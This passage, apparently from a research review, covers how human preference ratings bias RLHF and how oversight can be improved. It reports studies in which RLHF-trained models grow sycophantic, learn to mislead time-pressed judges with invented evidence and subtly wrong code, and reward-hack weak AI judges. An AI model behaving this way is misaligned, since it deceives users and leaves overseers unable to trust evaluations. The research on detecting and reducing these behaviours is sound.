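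They didn't test this, but some later figures are suggestive. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader score how strongly the answers in three preference datasets affirmed the user. They then calculated how much more often the more affirming answer was preferred than the less affirming one. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's early dataset, where crowdworkers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

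That pattern fits the conjecture, but it fits other explanations equally well, because the datasets also differ in their instructions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers. A controlled test would show the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't, and it would be cheap to run.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result, in KL divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that conveys a false belief:

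penalty = (1 / pressure) × ln(W₁ / W₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the medicine example, the penalty is ln(7.6)/5 = 0.405, which equals the raters' bias, and it brings confident wrong answers back down from 76% to 30%. They don't fall further because the constraint only requires that training do no harm. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the proposal is to use one average penalty for all prompts in practice.

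The weak point is the detector, which has to decide whether each answer written during training agrees with the user. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. Any detector will make errors, and training will reinforce answers that benefit from them. Suppose the detector in the medicine example misses one confident wrong answer in ten, always of the same kind. At a pressure of 5, the total share of confident wrong answers settles at 42% instead of 30%, and nearly half of them are of the kind that the detector misses. At a pressure of 10, the total share is 74%.

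The developer also has to know which users are mistaken, because penalizing all agreement would punish the model for confirming things that are true. Fein and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to remove sycophancy from reward models by deleting the direction in the models' internal representations that corresponds to agreement. This method worked well for simpler biases such as length, but for agreement they could not reduce the harmful kind without losing some of the helpful kind or making something else worse. Shapira and colleagues point to experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty did reduce sycophancy under best-of-N selection, so the idea can work. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

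### Sycophancy without biased raters

Because the bias comes from human preferences, Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from written rules or AI oversight. The evidence for such feedback is mixed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of an AI judge that followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the model still gave it a positive weight. One remedy the paper tries is to forbid positive weights on behaviours known to be bad, but this again requires somebody to detect those behaviours first.

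A reward gap can arise even when no judge prefers agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a model with public training data. After DPO, the model dropped correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%, even though none of the preference pairs showed a model giving way to a user on a fact. For about half of the pairs, the developers had simply labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO taught OLMo 3 the differences between the two models, including the sycophancy. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels swapped gave 0.6%.

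Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu 3, another open model, gave way to a bare "Are you sure?" most often after the earlier stage of training on example answers, and that DPO made this less common. The finding is compatible with the theory, in which the sign of the reward gap depends on the data. It also means that a model's sycophancy is weak evidence that its raters were biased.

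### Over-optimising an imperfect reward model

The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models add errors of their own, which a policy can also exploit. When this happens, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to predict gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

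Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic account of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller ones on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores the large model gave the policies rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the scores followed the curve d(a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are constants fitted to the results, so they peaked at d = a/(2b). Making the smaller reward models larger or training them on more data helped. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early.

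*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related algorithms, and correcting for answer length did not eliminate it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The pattern held in experiments even when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels.

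In both sets of experiments, the simulated rater was right by definition, apart from random noise. The loss therefore came from the reward model's own errors, which more comparisons reduce. The drift that Shapira and colleagues describe occurs even with a perfect reward model, and stopping training early limits it only by giving up some of its improvements elsewhere. In the medicine example, a pressure of 1 instead of 5 would hold confident wrong answers at 39%, but leave 10% of answers to ordinary questions wrong instead of almost none.

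## What paid raters get wrong, and how to set the task

Most of the known biases of sincere paid raters arise because raters with long queues tend to judge an answer's accuracy by its presentation. A rater can see tone, length and layout at a glance, but checking whether a painkiller is safe with a cold remedy takes a search and some reading. Judging by presentation often works, because people who write carefully also tend to get their facts right. But when an answer looks better than it is, this shortcut misleads most raters in the same direction.

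### Confident wording

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers checked each answer for errors, and the three researchers checked a sample of about 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

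| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they come from about 60 answers per style. Still, the two groups' figures differ by 22 percentage points on authoritative answers and by only 5 on cautious ones, a contrast that is hard to attribute to chance.

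Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because crowdworkers also missed most of the repetition in authoritative answers, and anyone can spot repetition by reading. The instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check for factual errors. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both answers, check each for seven kinds of error and give each an overall score.

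More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that may be justified, since good answers warrant more confidence.

### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for longer answers in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons with human labels. Raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score difference of only 0.23, but a reward model trained on these labels gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

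Raters who prefer longer answers are sometimes right, because a longer answer may be more complete. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the bias by balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this eliminated the reward model's preference for length. But its accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because the model had mostly learned to prefer longer answers.

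Length also has a modest effect in later measurements of human preferences. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were on average about three words longer than rejected ones. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where members of the public compare anonymous models. These voters are users rather than paid raters, but the sample is large enough to separate features that usually occur together. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to about 52%.

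The same analysis shows how easily a developer can overestimate the effect of formatting. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested bold text alone, it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning a vote. That fell to 19% once they accounted for other formatting, and to 11% once they also accounted for length and language. Lists had almost no effect of their own. Correcting the site's rankings for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but there was no sign that the corrected rankings measured ability better. Some voters may prefer bold text because it makes an answer easier to use.

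AI judges seem to have a stronger formatting bias than people. In a small check for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs in which one answer had headings, bullet points and bold text. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, which could easily be chance, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. A developer who doesn't want formatting to influence raters can show both answers as plain text.

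### Agreement with the user

Checking whether a user's belief is true takes more effort than checking whether an answer agrees with it, so raters may favor answers that agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early dataset. They used a language model to describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

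Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes this finding look less alarming. In the same dataset, raters preferred the more affirming answer 35.5% of the time and the less affirming one 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points, compared with 1.5 in Community Alignment. In Anthropic's data, the difference was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is right, compared with the 3.4 already mentioned for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Much of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from raters correctly rewarding answers that confirm something true. A reward model could still learn from these choices that agreement is good in general.

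Sharma and colleagues also tested this directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each pair of answers, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between one that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had not stated these beliefs themselves, so those who chose the wrong answer probably found it convincing rather than wanting their own views confirmed. The test was unusually hard, because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. The paper reports that sycophantic answers beat brief corrections 95% of the time, but that figure comes from a reward model's scores, not people's choices.

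### Time, fatigue and pay

Even with access to the web, raters make many mistakes when they work fast. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 crowdworkers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Each worker judged about 25 sentences an hour, and their judgments were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised accuracy to 80.6%. A majority vote of five equally accurate raters would have been right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so the workers probably made many of their mistakes on the same sentences.

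*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, documents American data workers' complaints about time pressure, unclear evaluation criteria, inadequate training, low wages and unpaid training time. It doesn't measure how these conditions affect the labels.

The effect of tiredness depends on how raters choose when they stop checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator either judges an item carefully or flips a coin. If tired raters in the medicine example flip a coin on a fifth of all pairs, their accuracy falls from 80% to 74% on ordinary pairs but rises from 40% to 42% on pairs where a confident wrong answer faces a cautious right one. Suppose they instead choose the more confident answer on that fifth, and confidence is unrelated to quality on ordinary pairs. They still score 74% on ordinary pairs,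 but only 32% on the misleading ones. More labels would repair the damage from coin-flipping but worsen the damage from choosing the more confident answer. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the more confident answer is the more realistic case.

Paying raters more for better work is an obvious remedy. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with a bonus proportional to measured quality. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could see quality directly. As the number n of checked items grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and 1/n for the proportional bonus. Going from 25 to 100 checked items per rater cuts the loss to about 42% of its former size with the threshold bonus and to 25% with the proportional bonus.

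The weakness of performance-based pay is how the developer measures quality. Liu and colleagues propose paying raters for self-consistency, but a rater who always trusts confident answers is perfectly consistent, even when those answers are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people corrected an AI's readings of emissions tables, performance-based pay did not improve accuracy. Such pay can make raters try harder, but that helps only if trying harder would lead them to the right answer.

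### A hypothesis about strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain changes what raters prefer as well as how carefully they work. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that lead the user towards practical help. The strain could come from the comparisons themselves or from moderation work that the raters also do for the same vendor. The shift from 50% to 53% in their example would happen if a fifth of the labels came from strained raters whose preference had moved by 15 percentage points.

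This remains a hypothesis. What is known about psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that it changes preference labels. The useful part is the audit plan, which predicts that:

- a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material;
- the change appears on prompts about grief, crisis or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral ones;
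- raters drift within a session, or change together when the vendor changes a policy or the share of distressing prompts jumps.

The hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and any changes to the instructions. The proposed pilot study would only test whether this style of comfort can be measured reliably in the output of three public models, so it could not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

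A developer with its own raters can store a timestamp, an anonymous rater number, the topic and the version of the instructions with every label. It can also randomly assign raters to see the same pairs either early or late in a session. If the late group chooses differently, the difficulty of the pairs can't be the reason.

### Raters who consult AI

Some paid raters now ask an AI model for its opinion. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Other developers allow it. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cover both web search and the use of language models. Raters who consult the same model may all repeat its mistakes, whether or not they are allowed to use it.

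Jain and colleagues tested ten kinds of AI assistance on the sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about. When raters saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. When they saw only search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and sent the remaining sentences to people who had this evidence. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

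As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether assistance helps after introducing it.

Raters also don't necessarily become wary after seeing an AI make mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, the accuracy of the AI's suggestions on the first three screens didn't affect how people handled the next seven. People who liked AI less were more accurate, because they corrected more of its errors.

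To measure how AI help influences raters, a study needs some raters who work without it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared one group of annotators who saw no suggestions with others who saw labels proposed by a language model. Without an unaided group, a rise in agreement between raters could mean that their work improved or only that they relied on the same source. If raters are secretly consulting a model, their labels should match its choices more closely than before, including on items where it is wrong.

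### One score or several

A single overall preference is quick to give and lets raters weigh everything they notice, but it reflects accuracy only weakly. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the user's request did.

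Asking separately about accuracy lets the developer decide how much it should count. But a rater's general impression of an answer may determine the score on every question, which is called a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by including answers written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, and crowdworkers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked the answers as less accurate. A developer can plant a few mismatched answers and see whether their accuracy scores drop. It is also a warning sign if a rater's scores for accuracy, style and relevance nearly always rise and fall together.

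Question order also affects ratings. Crowdworkers who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. A developer can therefore ask about accuracy before asking for a preference. But a checklist also draws attention away from problems not on it.

Splitting an overall preference into separate questions can also show which judgments raters make consistently. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked annotators which of two texts had the better content, which had the better style and which they would rather edit and use. Agreement was 0.78 for content, 0.64 for style and 0.40 for the last question.

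### Ties and "cannot tell"

Raters who must choose between two equally good answers often decide by tone or length, which turns a tie into a biased label. An "equally good" option avoids this, but it can leave little to train on. In the study of personalised texts, annotators could say that they would use either text, and the three annotators gave decisive answers on only 91, 35 and 43 of 396 items. A forced choice would have produced a label for every item, but most of those labels would have been meaningless.

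Developers should offer "cannot tell" and "equally good" as separate options, because the first describes the rater's knowledge and the second describes the answers. However, raters may use "cannot tell" to avoid work. Volunteer projects like the one that sorted the Serengeti camera-trap photographs have found that people overuse such options. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess", but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer.

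Even when people use the "cannot tell" option honestly, it helps only if the raters who are wrong feel unsure. On the misleading medicine pairs, 60 of every 100 raters choose the wrong answer. If half of all raters press "cannot tell", whichever answer they favour, 60% of the remaining labels are still wrong. If only 40 of the 60 misled raters press it, 33% are wrong. But the misled raters may feel quite certain, while those who half remember a warning about paracetamol hesitate. If only 20 of the 40 correct raters press it, 75% of the remaining labels are wrong.

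How raters use the button shows which problem a developer has. One rater who presses it far more often than others on the same items is probably avoiding work. If many raters press it on the same kind of question, they need a reference source, or the question needs a specialist.

### Graded or two-way answers

A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" lets a close call count for less than a clear one, if training uses the difference. But some raters choose mostly the ends of the scale and others mostly the middle, which a developer can see by plotting each rater's answers separately. The developer can check whether the grades are informative by having other raters judge the same pairs. They should reverse "slightly better" more often than "much better". If they don't, simply choosing the better response would be just as informative and quicker. Even if they do, the strong ratings may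 only mark the pairs that differ most in tone.

Scoring each answer on its own scale also lets a rater mark both as bad. Hosking and colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found that raters agree most when they see several answers together but score each one separately.

### Rules or free judgment

Written rules make raters more consistent and show them what the developer cares about, but any mistake in the rules spreads to every rater. Suppose the medicine company adds the reasonable-sounding rule "prefer the answer that responds directly to the question". The rule favours a plain yes over a warning, so raters' accuracy on the misleading pairs might fall from 40% to 20%. Agreement between two raters on those pairs would rise from 52% to 68%. If agreement improves after a rule change, the developer should use gold items, whose true labels are already known, to check whether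 accuracy has improved too.

Letting raters judge freely avoids imposing the developer's mistakes, and it suits questions of taste. But without a stated standard, raters can easily judge by whatever they notice quickly. Vague rules have the same problem, and raters will also interpret them differently, so disagreements will be concentrated on particular rules or kinds of prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests a way to combine rules and judgment. For each pair, it records whether the question is objective, whether it is controversial, what qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging it. A developer could require a fact check for objective questions and give raters more freedom on the rest.

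### Training raters or hiring specialists

Training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't turn raters into experts. On the misleading medicine pairs, a short lesson on combined remedies and a link to a reliable reference might raise each rater's accuracy from 40% to 55%. Each rater would then be right more often than wrong. A majority of five would be right 59% of the time instead of 32%, and adding raters would make the majority vote more accurate instead of less.

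Feedback during rater training should explain why an answer is wrong. Raters who learn only which answer the trainer wanted may adopt a shortcut, such as "choose the one with the warning". They would then do well on practice items but badly on pairs where the warning is false or unnecessary, so the practice set should include some of those pairs. If labels change suddenly on the day of a training session but accuracy on unfamiliar items doesn't improve, raters have probably learned such a shortcut.

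Specialists make sense where generalists would still be wrong more often than right. If one pharmacist with 95% accuracy judged all 2,000 misleading pairs, about 100 labels would be wrong, compared with 1,365 after a majority vote among five generalists. The company doesn't know which pairs are misleading, but it can send every question about combining medicines to the pharmacist. It should also have a second pharmacist judge some of the same pairs, because otherwise nobody would notice the first one's habits. Specialists may, for instance, prefer technical answers that ordinary users can't follow. The company could detect this by asking users to explain in their own words what the chosen answer told them to do.

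## When raters cannot see the error

Some answers are too hard to check in the time available, even for a willing rater. A summary of a long report may leave out the one paragraph that matters, or a program may fail only on unusual inputs. Raters with the same time limit tend to miss the same errors, so this is a shared bias, like trust in a confident tone. Training on their labels can reward answers whose faults are hard to find.

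### Judging answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. One answered reading questions from QuALITY, a dataset built on passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Judges saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model did the programming task described earlier, in which judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

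The judges were capable and had good reason to try. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. A practice round removed people who scored badly or simply agreed with the model, leaving 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. A correct reading judgment earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, a correct judgment made with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. Judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

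Wen and colleagues trained the reading model either with a reward model that had learned from human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions or with one that had learned from general votes in Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
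| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong more often than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual judges, depending on the task and reward, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

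The judges' written reasons help explain the change. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions were more relevant and sometimes included plausible statistics. It also quoted passages selectively, contradicted itself less and made subtler errors about cause and effect. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely on those tests instead of following the logic. On the reading task, judges more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence, so a "cannot tell" button would have caught few of these errors.

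### What the reward models could see

The main criticism concerns the training, not the human judgments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy saw only a short excerpt from the start of each story. Using GPT-4o, the critics estimated that this was too little to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to be persuasive.

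The critics first reproduced the original pattern: reward rose while accuracy fell. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original team argues that many developers cut long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, but the study's judges did have the passage. A competent developer would also avoid training a policy on questions it cannot answer. The reading results therefore probably exaggerate how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches a model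 to mislead.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect, so the programming result is the stronger evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval, correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less. This suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors harder to see.

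### More time and better tools

The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) cites an accuracy of 89% for annotators who had the text for QuALITY's hard questions. Wen and colleagues' judges, who had three minutes, were only 57 to 59% accurate even before the model was trained with RLHF. The comparison is rough, because those judges also had to read an argument that was often wrong.

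Fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues also improved between the first and third rounds, from 75.1% to 82.7% without AI help. The improvement may come from practice or from the slower pace, which fell from about 25 ratings an hour to 13.

Extra time doesn't help much when raters lack the necessary knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked experienced contractors to review code for OpenAI. They took a median of 50 minutes per example and could run the code and consult manuals. The reviewers still caught far fewer planted bugs than AI models did. They made fewer comments, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

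Tools can make particular checks faster. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software marked whether each quotation appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. This check catches invented quotations but not real ones chosen selectively. Search results and quotations from sources also helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. Wen and colleagues' programmers found that a tool for running code is only as useful as the tests the rater thinks of.

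### Written critiques

A critique points the rater to a possible fault. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, read a question and an answer and commented on specific passages. To train it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The same contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see whether a critique had found it, a task that would otherwise have been too hard for them.

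Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring ChatGPT errors to human critiques 63% of the time. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. This difference probably overstates the benefit of showing critiques, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect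 criticisms.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist, and nobody knew which balance between the two would give the best training labels. The study did not train a policy on labels made with a critic's help. It warns that critics may remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with a setup in which a single AI adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The single-adviser setup is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary feedback, where a rater judges one persuasive answer.

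Three trials with human judges favour debate. Khan and colleagues tested it on QuALITY stories that the judges could not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19, with some judges who held mainstream views and some who held sceptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 judges across five experiments.

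| Trial | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (separate unaided baseline) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor, but it is above 50%, so majority voting could now help rather than harm. Carro and colleagues' best method for combining judges, a weighted vote, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

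Debate may also work better with persuasive models. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports the same contrast with skilled humans as the debaters instead of AI models. RLHF also selects for answers that raters approve of, so feedback on single answers may become less accurate in the same way.

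Debate doesn't always help. Jain and colleagues showed one round of opposing AI arguments to fact-checkers who could also search the web. The arguments neither helped nor misled the fact-checkers, perhaps because they ignored them. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier work and likewise found no consistent advantage when debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Debate therefore looks most useful where raters cannot consult the source.

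*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate during training, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The policy solved maths problems, and with debate it also learned to criticise its own solutions. Without a critic, the policy learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held steady. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Nobody has shown that human judges would withstand the same training pressure.

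### Splitting the task or sharing it with AI

Another approach is to divide a hard question into parts that a person can check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident about. The model split each question, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and it combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, 18 on a set of very difficult exam questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. These gains come from small samples, with only about 30 questions from QuALITY and 15 from the exam.

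Splitting did not improve the detection of deception. The parts mostly concerned what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. Raters who each see only one part can miss an error that depends on how the parts fit together.

Jain and colleagues sent people only the items on which the AI was unsure, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone even before raters received any help. On the 280 sentences that went to people, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on eight datasets, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so sending people exactly those items could have raised accuracy to 77.8%. But the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not identify them. A developer should check whether the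 AI is less confident when it is wrong before sending raters only the cases on which it is unsure.

### Automatic checks

Where software can check the answer, it may be better not to ask raters about correctness. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, training against an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered a little under half of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer key. The check has to be thorough, however. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also automatic, but it used two easy tests, which many incorrect programs that looked right could pass.

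Software can also do some of the checking. In the medicine example, a program could look up each product's ingredients in a database and flag any that appear twice. Raters would still judge whether the answer was clear and considerate, and a pharmacist could check products missing from the database.

### When raters defer to the assistant

Any assistant that suggests a verdict can replace the raters' separate mistakes with its own. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who had started out right kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time when the single adviser argued for a false position. Xu and colleagues found a milder problem when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. This mainly led people to adopt correct suggestions and did little to help them catch the AI's errors. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant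 5.3 points where it was wrong.

Suppose the medicine company gives its raters an assistant that is right on 95% of the 8,000 ordinary pairs. Each rater copies its verdict half the time and otherwise judges alone, with the usual 80% accuracy. The majority of five is wrong on about 338 pairs, down from 463 without the assistant. But on the 400 pairs where the assistant is wrong, each rater's accuracy falls to 40%, and the majority is wrong on about 273 of them instead of about 23. The labels are better overall, but about four fifths of the errors now match the assistant's mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern, such as overlooking a certain type of medicine, the reward model can learn that pattern.

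The usual quality checks may not reveal this. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators labelled conversations about health and local politics, and some of the annotators saw AI suggestions. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but didn't work faster. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the AI, its measured performance rose because its suggestions had influenced those labels.

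One safeguard is to record the rater's judgment before showing the assistant's, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did in a multilingual labelling project. The developer can then see which raters changed their minds and in which direction. On items whose true labels are known, the developer should measure the raters' accuracy separately for cases where the assistant is wrong, because average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on those cases falls sharply.

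### Deciding whether a task is within reach

Before collecting labels on a large scale, a developer can run a small trial for each kind of task:

1. Choose about 200 pairs of the same kind, including answers from the latest policy.
2. Have one rater judge each pair under normal conditions and record the time taken. Have a second group judge the same pairs without a time limit.
3. Have at least two experts judge the pairs independently, with no time limit or AI verdicts but with any other tools they want. Set aside pairs on which they disagree.
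4. Compare the raters' choices with the experts', and don't use the labels if accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

The minimum accuracy has to be well above 50%, because at 60% accuracy even random mistakes multiply the number of labels needed by about 25. A sensible rule is to require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 60%. With 200 pairs, the measured accuracy must then be at least about 67%.

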